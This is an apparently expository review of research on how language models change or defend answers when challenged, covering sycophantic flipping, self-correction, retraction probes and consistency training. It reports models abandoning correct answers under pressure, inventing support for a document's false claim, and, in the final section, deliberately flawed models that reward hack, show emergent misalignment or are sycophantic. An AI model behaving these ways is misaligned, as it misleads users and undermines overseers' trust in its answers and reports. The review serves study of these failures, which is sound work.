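A model may change its answer when challenged, even if the challenge gives it no reason to. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 questions on maths and reasoning. After each answer they sent either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", whether or not the answer was right. They built on the FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues, in which similar challenges often lowered accuracy on classification tasks. The table gives the number of right answers, with the number of answers corrected and the number made wrong in brackets.

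| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (7 fixed, 2 spoiled) | 166 (11 fixed, 14 spoiled) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | **67** (6 fixed, 72 spoiled) | 114 (11 fixed, 30 spoiled) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (10 fixed, 9 spoiled) | **49** (11 fixed, 93 spoiled) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (12 fixed, 6 spoiled) | 77 (18 fixed, 14 spoiled) |

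Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 71% of its right answers when told it was wrong, but asking "Are you sure?" had almost no net effect. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, losing more than half its right answers when asked "Are you sure?" Gemini 3 Pro was stable under both messages. Initial accuracy did not predict how the models would respond, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at almost the same level. All four models tested date from 2025, and their successors may respond differently.

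It can be reasonable for a model to take an objection seriously, because in ordinary conversation people probably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with 131 right and 69 wrong answers. If people objected four times as often to wrong answers, an objection would lower the chance that an answer was right from 66% to 131 / (131 + 4 × 69), or 32%. But Claude found the right answer to only 11 of the 69 questions it had got wrong, so its first answer would still have been more likely to be right than a new one. It could reasonably have expressed doubt without changing its answer.

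Saadat and Nemzer also asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. They averaged these ratings over all questions, counting the ratings for wrong answers as negative, and called the result a calibration score. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 69.0. But a model with 169 right and 31 wrong answers would also score 69.0 if it always gave its confidence as 100. The score is therefore no evidence that Gemini was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, as a model would need to be to choose which answers to defend.

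The experiment had no neutral message, so it can't show how many answers would have changed on any second attempt. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) included one in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the products of chemical reactions and tested it after each of three training stages. When a neutral message asked it to review its answer, the model abandoned 3% to 6% of its right answers, depending on the stage. When told the answer was wrong, it abandoned 22% to 32%. It fixed only about 6% of its wrong answers after being told they were wrong.

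Most of the drop in accuracy in this experiment therefore came from telling the model its answer was wrong, and little came from asking it to look again. Further training made the model more accurate but also more vulnerable to being told it was wrong. After the first stage of training, its accuracy was 3.7 percentage points lower when it was told it was wrong than when it was asked for a neutral review. After the last stage, the difference was 9.2 points.

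The neutral review did not help either. Accuracy was 0.2 to 1 percentage point lower after the review than when the model answered the question afresh. A vote among nine independent answers did improve accuracy substantially. For most types of reaction, voting with the first-stage model did at least as well as a single answer from the fully trained one. The model is small and specialised, so the exact percentages may not carry over to general chatbots.

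These results matter for how a confrontation is worded. Telling a model "You have said both 1955 and 1960" gives it true information about its own answers, while telling it "Your answer is wrong" encourages it to change its answer whether or not that answer is correct. A researcher who sends only the second message, and only after wrong answers, would count the resulting changes as successful corrections.

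### The same error under another name

Models also respond differently to an error depending on who appears to have made it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error into either the user's message or the model's own reply. For example, the model pointed out the mistake when the user's message said that 1 + 1 is 3, but ended its turn without correcting it when the statement was in its own reply.

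Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is how much less often, proportionally, it reaches the right answer in its own case than in the user's. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time in the user's case and 28% in its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28 / 0.80 = 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without extended reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Reasoning models showed little or none.

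When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error and had the model continue from there, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% in reasoning mode.

The likely cause is that ordinary training data rarely shows people correcting their own mistakes. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several training sets. Typical examples in the sets for ordinary chatbots contained none, while those in two large sets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170. Llama 3.1 8B's blind spot shrank by 76.0% after training on only 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets.

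The 64.5% figure applies to errors that Tsui inserted into models' replies. Many of these errors were trivial, and the models could often have answered correctly, so the figure does not show how many of their own errors models could fix if someone relabelled them. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, which relabelling does not provide.

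The "Wait" result also comes only from replies that contained an error, so it cannot show how often the word would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. GPT-5.2's response to "Are you sure?" suggests that this risk can be serious.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the problems on which the model did not explicitly correct it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and name any mistake. To compare the effects of different labels, in some versions they first repeated the false statement verbatim, labelled as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in a "memory" supplied by the system.

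The repeated statement made models much more likely to reject the claim explicitly. In 10 of 12 model-task combinations, at least one label produced a statistically significant increase, and the largest increase in each of these was between 23 and 93 percentage points. Repetition alone does not explain the increase, because for Qwen2.5-72B a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the share of explicit rejections by only 6.7 points, while a copy in the memory raised it by 53.3. When the prompt gave a general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors, the share fell from 16.7% to 3.3%.

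But the models did not reach the right final answer significantly more often. Chen and colleagues checked this for two models on 30 maths problems each:

| Where the second copy appeared | Qwen2.5-72B: rejected the claim | Qwen2.5-72B: right final answer | Llama 3.3 70B: rejected the claim | Llama 3.3 70B: right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
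| User's message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Calculator output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | **86.7%** |
| System memory | **70.0%** | 80.0% | **86.7%** | 56.7% |

Without a second copy, Llama never rejected the false claim, but it still reached the right answer in 70% of cases. In those cases, it redid the calculation correctly and left the error in its reasoning without mentioning it. None of the differences in final accuracy is statistically significant, and with 30 problems only a large difference would have been.

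This may also explain why Tsui found that labels affect the final answer. Tsui did not tell the models to check their own replies, whereas Chen and colleagues always told the model to check its reasoning. That instruction may be enough to make a model recalculate, while the label mainly affects whether the model mentions the error.

An explicit rejection of the false claim therefore does not reliably indicate that the final answer is right. When the copy was in the system memory, Llama rejected the claim in 26 of 30 responses but gave only 17 right final answers, so at least nine responses rejected the claim and still got the problem wrong. Such a rejection may also not be a retraction, because a model that writes "the memory is incorrect" has not acknowledged that its own reasoning contained the same claim.

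## Evidence on whether the judgement changed or only the wording

When a model responds to a confrontation with "I was wrong", it may now treat the earlier claim as false, or it may only be producing the usual reply to an objection. The experiments with relabelled errors give reason to doubt that the judgement changed, because models rejected a false claim far more often without reaching significantly more right answers.

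### Four signs of a real revision

Suppose a model has written both that a bridge opened in 1931 and that it opened in 1936, and settles on 1931 when someone points out the conflict. Four tests help to find out whether more than the wording has changed:

1. The new answer holds in a fresh conversation, where nobody has objected to anything.
2. Related answers change with it. Asked how old the bridge was in 1941, the model now answers ten years, not five.
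3. Confidence follows accuracy. Across many revisions, the model is more confident in the ones that are right than in the ones that are wrong.
4. Internal measures move. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), now rates 1936 as less likely to be true than before.

The first test, which uses a fresh conversation, can show whether the model reaches 1931 without the pressure of the objection. It does not test for lasting learning, because a conversation does not change a model's weights, the stored numbers that hold what it learned in training. If the model changed its answer for a good reason, such as recounting the circles in a picture, a fair test supplies the same evidence again but leaves out the earlier answers and the objection.

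Only the third test involves the truth. A model could pass the other three after switching from a right answer to a wrong one.

### Answers that models could have taken back

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, looked for wrong answers that a model had the knowledge to reject. They collected them as follows:

1. They asked three small open models questions that often produce errors. Some asked for a person with a certain profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. Others asked for a child of someone whose child is the more famous of the two.
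2. They asked the same model separate questions about its answer. If it had named Hillary Clinton, they asked where she was born.
3. They kept a wrong answer only if these replies conflicted with the original question, for example because the model placed Clinton's birth in Chicago.
4. They added right answers that the model could confirm in the same way.
5. They put each answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. Another model judged whether the continuation took the answer back.

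Each wrong answer contradicts another of the model's answers. For example, the model lists Clinton as a native of New York but elsewhere gives her birthplace as Chicago. Nobody showed the model the conflict, so the experiment measures whether it retracts wrong answers without being confronted.

The three smaller models rarely retracted their wrong answers. On professions and birthplaces, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 25.8% of them, Olmo 2 7B 13.2% and Qwen2.5 7B 11.2%. On the questions about children, the figures were 14.8%, 1.5% and 2.9%, respectively. The criterion was lenient, because the judge counted any continuation that mentioned a mismatch as a retraction, even without an admission of error. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, retracted 53.0% of its wrong answers about professions and birthplaces. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which retract often but also try out alternatives needlessly.

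Small changes in the question's wording had a large effect on retraction rates. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 46.1% of the wrong answers when the question began "Can you name", but only 5.8% when it ended "Just name one." The model had the same knowledge each time, so a low retraction rate is weak evidence of what a model knows.

Sample agreement did not predict retraction either. Yang and Jia drew five answers to each question and checked whether the model was more likely to take back an answer it seldom repeated. The AUROC was 0.533, barely better than chance, so the model was hardly more likely to retract the answers that a detector would flag as unstable.

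### Changing an internal signal changes retraction

A probe predicted retraction much better. Yang and Jia trained it on 2,400 short answers, half right and half wrong, to unrelated questions, and then applied it to the models' own answers. It predicted poorly whether those answers were right, but the models tended to retract the answers it rated as wrong and let stand those it rated as right. Yang and Jia call what the probe measures the model's momentary belief, which can differ from the knowledge that the separate questions bring out.

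This was only a correlation, so they also changed the signal directly, a method called steering. From the same unrelated questions they calculated

v = (average activation after right answers) − (average activation after wrong answers).

Subtracting a multiple of v from the activations at the last piece of an answer makes the rest of the network treat the answer as wrong, and adding it makes the network treat the answer as right. The researchers did not change the activations at any later words. In some runs they also added the word "is" after the answer so that the model could not stop there.

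The table covers Llama 3.1 8B on 601 wrong and 601 right answers about professions and birthplaces. The last column follows from the precision and recall that Yang and Jia report.

| Condition | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 25.8% | 2.8% |
| "is" added | 57.4% | 12.1% |
| "is" added, steered towards "wrong" | 97.2% | **96.2%** |
| "is" added, steered towards "right" | 32.1% | 0.5% |
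| Fine-tuned to retract | 84.5% | 23.6% |

Steering the model towards "wrong" made it retract nearly all its answers, whether or not they were true. The intervention controls whether the model retracts an answer but does not help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

Part of the effect came from the model checking its answer. The unchanged model ended its sentence directly after the answer in 74.1% of cases, which left no room for a check. Steering towards "wrong" lowered this to 0.2%, and steering towards "right" raised it to 98.7%. When the model kept writing, it often added a birthplace or profession, which exposed the conflict. For example, when asked for a television actor born in Johannesburg, a steered model wrote that Sterling K. Brown isn't from there and named Sharlto Copley instead. Adding "is" more than doubled retraction on these questions even without steering, but made no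 difference on the questions about children.

Steering still worked after Yang and Jia had added "is", so verification explained only part of the effect. They traced most of the rest to the information that the answer passes on to later words. Models move information between words through a mechanism called attention. Its weights set how strongly one word draws on another, and its value vectors carry the content. Copying only the value vectors from a steered model into an unsteered one made it retract 97.8% of the wrong answers. Copying only the attention weights that steering changed most gave 59.4%, hardly more than the 57.4% without steering.

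The causal claim is well supported. Changing the signal on the same questions affected retractions, which would not happen if question difficulty alone explained both the low probe scores and the retractions. Yang and Jia also derived the signal from data that contained no retractions, and changing it worked in both directions in all three models.

They then fine-tuned Llama on examples that ended with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". The share of wrong answers it retracted rose to 84.5%, and the probe's ratings moved closer to the truth, so the model passed a version of the fourth test that also involves accuracy. However, it now also retracted almost a quarter of its right answers, and the test questions were of the same type as the training questions. Separate training gave a better balance on the questions about children, where the model retracted 90.3% of its wrong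 answers and 10.2% of its right ones.

### What a probe may measure instead of belief

Steering shows that the signal influences retraction, but it doesn't show that the signal is a belief. The wrong answers in the probe's training data came from GPT-4-turbo, so the probe might partly measure how typical an answer is for its question. It might also measure whether the model is about to keep its answer. Either kind of signal would fit the steering results, since both could influence whether the model continues with a correction.

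A probe can also find information that a model does not use. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) had a small model, Gemma 3 4B, classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. The model called 8 of the 17 coherent statements paradoxes. Its answers separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 0.67, while a probe on its activations reached 0.79. But Lee wrote all the coherent statements as controls to match the others, so the probe may have picked up some other difference between the two groups.

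The most serious difficulty is that such a signal can change meaning within a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to basic yes-or-no questions. When they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should reverse every answer, the classifier labelled the false answers as true.

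The classifier might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a new one that also had to work on opposite day. They also replayed longer conversations to the model. In one, the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The signal reversed for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for unrelated questions. The model's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general science questions.

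Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversal as role-play. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the signal switched back and forth as each side spoke. Science fiction stories had much less effect. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so the direction that Yang and Jia found for isolated questions may not work the same way after a long exchange. Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations. They also read the signal after the answer was in the text, so they could not establish whether the signal had caused anything.

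Confronting a model also puts it in the role of someone who has made a mistake. If a probe classifies the old claim as false immediately afterwards, it may be detecting only this role rather than a changed judgement. Running the probe again in a fresh conversation, with the same evidence but no objection, would help to distinguish the two.

### Stable answers that give way

Getting the same answer every time from one prompt is weak evidence that a model will keep that answer when the context changes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until several simulated agents agreed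 on Jacob Palis.

Xu and colleagues propose checking the facts around an answer too, much as the second test does. For a question with m related questions, their score is

p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where each p is the share of samples in which the model answers that question correctly. A model that is always right about the target, and right 90%, 90% and 40% of the time on three related questions, scores 0.69. If it never gets one of the related questions right, it scores 0.

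Among questions with perfect or nearly perfect sample agreement, accuracy fell less on those with high scores. Xu and colleagues compared the top and bottom 35% by score when other agents exerted pressure. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 17.6% in the top group and 28.8% in the bottom group. The reasoning version's accuracy fell by 11.3% and 22.6% respectively, and two other models showed similar gaps. These tests used a single piece of interference, which may be why accuracy fell much less than in the first experiment.

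Despite its name, the "neighbor-consistency" measure requires an answer key, and a model whose false answers all fit together would score 0. The results therefore show that a true answer is more robust when the model also knows related facts. They don't show whether a coherent set of errors would be equally robust, which matters for a model that has revised several related answers in the wrong direction.

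A model that gives way may still have had a real judgement. Agreement among several independent sources can be a good reason to reconsider, although in this experiment the context was always misleading. Asking a model to reconsider often reversed some of the loss. When Xu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-30B, the loss in the bottom group shrank from 28.8% to 16.0%, so an answer given under pressure may be no more settled than the one it replaced.

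### Whether the stated reasons explain the change

A model that changes its answer usually gives reasons, which a reader may take as proof of a real revision. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) checked whether the reasons change along with the answer. The study tested eight models on 200 factual questions, giving them documents with false answers. In one version, the document came after the model's earlier answer. In another, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases on obscure subjects, the same model gave opposite answers in the two versions.

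Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from pairs of responses and measured how similar the remaining reasoning was in meaning. Average similarity was 0.784 when the two answers were opposite and 0.817 when they were the same, compared with 0.140 for unrelated questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was asked twice for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. Both times it recalled him as a Japanese astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It accepted "politician" once and rejected it once, with a confidence of 4 out of 5 each time.

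Most of the reasoning evidently recited facts that could accompany either answer. But the similarity measure responds mainly to shared subject matter, and a single sentence can change a conclusion. When Claude accepted "politician", it added a weak reason for doing so, that there might be another man of the same name. The two versions also gave different instructions, and the conflict was between a model and a document, not between two of a model's own claims. The study shows that similar reasoning can accompany opposite answers, but it does not show what caused the change.

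GPT-4o was the only model tested whose reasoning became reliably less similar when its answer changed. It cited specific facts in one version and wrote that it had no specific knowledge in the other. Across three reasoning models, the hidden reasoning changed more than the explanation shown to the user (similarity of 0.709 versus 0.787), although Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for most of the difference.

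The third test concerns confidence, which was weakly informative. On obscure subjects, models were slightly more confident when they had answered the question correctly before seeing any document, but the correlation was 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Claude often followed the document with high confidence even when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge. Such ratings might help to sort thousands of revisions, but they are too unreliable to verify an individual revision.

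Some models invented support for their new answer. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that Douglas County, Nebraska, had a village of that name, which it does not. Jeripity Venkata estimates that about 9% of the answers in which Llama followed a document claimed independent knowledge in this way. To a reader, such an answer looks like a revision made for a specific reason. Asking about the village in a fresh conversation, without the document, would be a better test of whether the model's judgement had changed than reading its explanation.

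Conversely, a model can state that its answer is wrong and then give it again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists "answer thrashing" among the behaviours relevant to model welfare. *Answer Thrashing*, a page of notes on the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case in which the model repeatedly wrote 81.0 milliwatts, although it had identified the answer as 405 or 810, and wrote that it kept giving the wrong number. According to the notes, this behaviour occurs in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, and the model usually recovers.

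### Explaining a contradiction away

A confronted model can also keep both claims and explain how they fit together. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, made a task of this. In their example, "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" are compatible if Cassie buys it for her colleagues. An explanation succeeds if it meets two conditions:

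- It does not contradict the first statement.
- Together with the first statement, it makes the second one very likely.

A language model judged both conditions on 195 pairs of statements that it had first classified as contradictory. Chan and colleagues tested 13 models, each with and without a reasoning mode. The success rate ranged from 11.3% for the smallest model without reasoning to 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. Most failures came from the second condition. The judge matched two human annotators on 82.3% of the 79 explanations where the annotators agreed.

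Reasoning mode helped every model, but doubling the length of the reasoning was associated with 44% lower odds of success, even after Chan and colleagues controlled for the model and for how many people had called the pair contradictory. Harder pairs may still have caused both the longer reasoning and the failures. Two other studies describe a similar pattern. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports more self-contradiction in wrong reasoning than in right reasoning of the same length, and *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examines models that reach the right answer and then abandon it as they continue reasoning.

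Skill at this task could make confrontation safer, because detectors raise false alarms and a model that can identify why two claims are compatible need not drop a true one. For example, an answer that puts a cup both to the left and to the right of a doll may need only a sentence explaining that the viewpoints differ. Many of Chan and colleagues' pairs were debatable in this way. On average, only 62% of annotators had called them contradictory.

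But neither condition requires the explanation to be true. Nothing in the two statements indicates that Cassie has colleagues. If a model can make almost any two claims seem compatible, its success is weak evidence that they are. Suppose a detector flags 100 contradictions, of which 10 are only apparent, and the model finds a convincing explanation for 9 of those 10. If it also finds one for 54 of the 90 real contradictions, only 9 of its 63 explanations (14%) are for claims that are actually compatible. If it finds one for only 5 of the real contradictions, the share is 9 of 14 (64%). An explanation is therefore better evidence of compatibility when it comes from a model that often fails to find one for real contradictions.

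A confrontation that rewards a model for any consistent answer would encourage such explanations. The model that gave two opening years for a bridge could write that the road opened in 1931 and the railway in 1936. This removes the contradiction but keeps both years, and it adds a claim about a railway that may not exist. That claim needs checking against a source. If no source is available, someone can at least ask the model in a new conversation what kinds of traffic the bridge carries, without mentioning either year.

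## Experiments that train models to be consistent

Training changes a model's weights, which confronting the model does not, so it could make the model's answers consistent before anyone notices a conflict. The usual training objectives score each answer separately, so researchers who train for consistency add a score that depends on two or more answers at once.

### Scoring two answers together

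Pres and colleagues write this score as φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂), where x₁ and x₂ are related questions and y₁ and y₂ are the model's answers. It is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training then maximises

L(θ) + λ × E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)],

where θ stands for the model's weights, L is the usual objective, E is the average over answers sampled from the model, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

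Suppose x₁ asks whether a bridge opened in 1931 and x₂ asks whether it opened in 1936. The score is −1 if the model answers Yes to both and 0 otherwise. If it answers Yes 60% of the time for 1931 and 30% of the time for 1936, the average score is −0.6 × 0.3 = −0.18. Lowering the 30% by one percentage point improves the average by 0.006, while lowering the 60% by one point improves it by 0.003. Training therefore pushes harder against the less frequent Yes, much as a solver drops the claim with the lower confidence. If the bridge opened in 1936, the model becomes more consistent but less accurate.

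The exact rule also matters, because it can penalise correct answers. Pres and colleagues' rule for facts requires opposite answers to any two statements that contradict each other. It would penalise a model for answering No to both 1931 and 1936 as the year the bridge opened, even if the bridge opened in 1934. Their own example has the same problem. In it, a model taught that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Both statements are false, since Meiji had successors and historians usually end the feudal period at the start of his reign. A model that correctly rejected both would score −1. For pairs like these, a safer rule would penalise a model only for answering Yes to both.

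Researchers can also train for consistency without adding φ to the objective. The model generates answers to related questions, a program discards the inconsistent ones, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the rest. Pres and colleagues describe deductive closure training, which Akyürek and colleagues introduced in 2024, as roughly one round of this procedure. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. The aim is for a model that learns a new fact to also change its answers to questions that depend on that fact.

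### The case for the objective, and its risks

Pres and colleagues argue that many failures can't be detected from a single answer. A model might call a poem excellent to a user who likes it and weak to a user who dislikes it. Either reply could be reasonable, and only comparing them shows that the model is following the user's opinion. Comparison is also needed to show that a model's answers depend on how a question is worded or on the user's apparent gender. Developers usually treat these as separate problems, but a single objective could cover them all.

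Training can also target consistency between a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour, as *Self-CTRL* (2026) does with reinforcement learning. If a model complies with a kind of request that it refuses according to its own description, training can make it consistent by changing either the behaviour or the description. Someone still has to decide which change is desirable.

One objection is that this approach only moves the difficulty into writing the rule φ. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is much easier than producing consistent answers. This is plausible for simple pairs, but a judge that wrongly flagged consistent answers as contradictory would train a model to give up true claims.

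The paper acknowledges two other risks. A model can avoid contradictions by saying very little, so training must also reward helpful and specific answers or keep the model close to its original behaviour. Consistency training may also make a model too rigid for tasks in which the answer should depend on context, and it could lose capability as a result. The paper leaves open how much. It argues for a research programme and reports no new experiments, so the evidence has to come from other studies.

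### Better answers without an answer key

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trained a model that answers from retrieved documents, rewarding it for giving similar answers to several paraphrases of the same question. Training on consistency alone raised accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. On Natural Questions, another such set, accuracy was 59.0%, compared with 61.0% for a system without this training. The paper attributes the gains to correct answers recurring across paraphrases more often than invented ones. That explanation would not apply to an error the model repeats for every paraphrase.

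Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used consistency to replace human labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a set of examples, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, as true or false. It looks for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α × [log P(y₁ | all other labels) + log P(y₂ | all other labels) + …] − (number of contradictory pairs),

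where yᵢ is the label of example i and α is a weight. The part in square brackets is called mutual predictability. To calculate it, a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, reads the other labelled examples and assigns a probability to the remaining label. This resembles the coherence measure of Qiu and colleagues, except that the model predicts each label from all the others and not just from those before it.

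Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

Logical consistency requires opposite labels for the two claims about honesty, and for the two about code. This leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of them pair honesty with cheating, or lying with correct code, and their labels would be hard for a model to predict from one another. The other two sets are either entirely right or entirely wrong, and the meaning the model has learned for "harmless" favours the right one.

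Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and then adds or revises one at a time. When two labels contradict each other, it tries the consistent alternatives and picks the one with the highest score. It keeps any change that raises U and, mostly early in the search, some that lower it. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the finished labels. The table gives the models' accuracy on new examples, in percent.

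| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on human labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Recognising true answers (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Guessing the gender of a blog's author | 80.5 | | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | | 65.5 | 65.2 | **68.0** |

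ICM used no correct labels, yet came within about one percentage point of training on them. It also beat human labels on Alpaca, but each human label came from one annotator, while the answer key was a majority vote among four. On the blog task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then used the labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic model scored this assistant about as highly, on average, as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. The ICM-trained assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

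Most of the success came from mutual predictability. Removing the logical constraints made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse. On Alpaca, however, the search without them almost always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

The method also needs a concept that is already prominent in the pretrained model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that methods of this kind tend to follow whichever feature is most prominent in the model, even if the prompt asks for another. When the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, most of the methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least about as well as they matched explicitness. If agreement with the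 user is more prominent in a model than truth, a coherent set of labels may reflect what users would like to hear.

ICM compares more than 2,000 labels in each of these tasks, so a wrong label can conflict with many right ones. In contrast, a model confronted with two different opening years it gave for a bridge may have nothing else to compare them with.

### Training models that already have a flaw

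If consistency training strengthens whatever a model does most regularly, it could also strengthen bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately given one of four flaws:

- Reward hacking means exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded, for example by writing a program that only contains the answers to its tests.
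- Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that develops after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy is agreeing with users even when they are wrong, in this case about the greatest common divisor of two numbers.
- A spurious correlation is an accidental pattern that a model relies on, in this case that restaurant reviews mentioning "ambiance" are positive.

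They started from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the five smaller ones, they repeated the training for each flaw five times, and for the two largest they did it once. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In the first five, the flawed model answers new prompts, a program selects or revises the answers, and the model trains on the result:

- Self-confidence keeps whichever of three answers the model finds most probable.
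- Diverse decoding generates three answers by different methods, and a separate model picks the best.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it matches what the model says when it reasons step by step or replies in a structured format.
- Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model grade its answer and adds the grade to the training text.
- Bias-augmented training teaches the model to answer a prompt containing a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong opinion, as it would without the cue.
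- Activation consistency training uses the same pairs of prompts but matches the model's activations instead of its answers.

The table shows the average change in how often each flaw appeared, in percentage points, for the five smaller models. The last row is a control in which the model trained on its own most likely answers. Africa and Mani ran this control on four of the five models.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy | Spurious correlation |
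|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate before | 76.1% | 18.0% | 77.6% | 40.3% |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 | +2.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 | +2.5 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 | +0.1 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 | −2.7 |
| Bias-augmented training | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 | −13.2 |
| Activation consistency | **−55.2** | −17.2 | **+18.8** | +9.5 |
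| Control: own answers only | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +1.2 |

Across all seven methods and model sizes, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. Reliance on the spurious correlation fell in half of the runs, the same share expected by chance. Results varied widely between runs, so the averages are rough. Scores on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from almost zero to an average of 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

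Earlier studies used the last two methods to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that those studies began with ordinary models, which usually gave sound answers to prompts without a cue. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the answers used for training were often sycophantic too. This may not be the whole explanation, because the prompt without a cue in their example contains no opinion to agree with.

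### Where the changes came from

Africa and Mani also proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a flaw more common if higher-scoring answers are more often flawed. The effect grows with the number of answers to choose from. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are flawed and a program keeps the highest-scoring of three. If flawed answers always score higher than sound ones, the program keeps a flawed answer unless all three are sound, so the share of flawed answers rises to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If flawed answers always score lower, the share drops to 12.5%. If scores are unrelated to the flaw, it stays at 50%.

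In most of the experiments, an answer's score had little relation to whether it had the flaw. In one case, when answers were grouped by score, the share with reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56% across the groups. When Africa and Mani varied the number of candidate answers for one model, generating just one, which left nothing to choose from, reduced reward hacking about as much as any larger number did, or by more.

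The paper concludes that most of the effects came from training on the model's own outputs, which as a set differ from what it would normally write. The control reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, more than self-confidence, multi-view consistency or self-rewarding did, which supports this conclusion for the smaller changes. But diverse decoding and bias-augmented training both did significantly better than the control, so the same explanation can't account for the largest reductions.

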